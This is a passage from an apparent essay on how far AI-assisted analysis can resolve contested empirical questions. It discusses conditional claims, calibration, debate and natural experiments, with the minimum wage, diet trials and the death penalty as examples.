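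A middle position is that people can verify conditional claims. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, argues that an AI system should assert only what its evidence supports, and should also state the stronger claim that the evidence does not support. For New Jersey, the system would report that the law added 2.75 workers per restaurant if parallel trends held, and would add that this does not support the stronger claim that higher minimum wages do not reduce employment. Li writes about AI research in general, but Manski uses bounds to apply much the same principle to the death penalty.

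Conditional claims are the easiest to defend and are enough for many purposes, but they are less useful to an official who must decide whether the condition holds. Someone also has to judge what the evidence supports, and experts may disagree about that too. Sacks and Yamada, for example, drew opposite conclusions from overlapping sets of diet trials.

Optimists expect AI to help answer the questions themselves. Rahman and colleagues see debate as a way to get closer to the truth on contested questions, though they tested it on claims that fact-checkers had already settled. A better argument for optimism comes from Angrist and Pischke, who credited progress in economics to research design. If AI helps researchers find more natural experiments, or assemble records that were too expensive to collect, some disputes could narrow as the one over hormones did.

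How much AI analysis helps depends on what has kept the question open. A decisive diet trial would still need tens of thousands of people to change what they eat for years, and faster analysis would hardly reduce the cost. Research on the death penalty lacks good data on the sentences murderers would otherwise receive, and language models might extract those from court files fairly cheaply. That would address one of the National Research Council's objections, but legislators would still decide which states have the death penalty, so it would not be randomly assigned.
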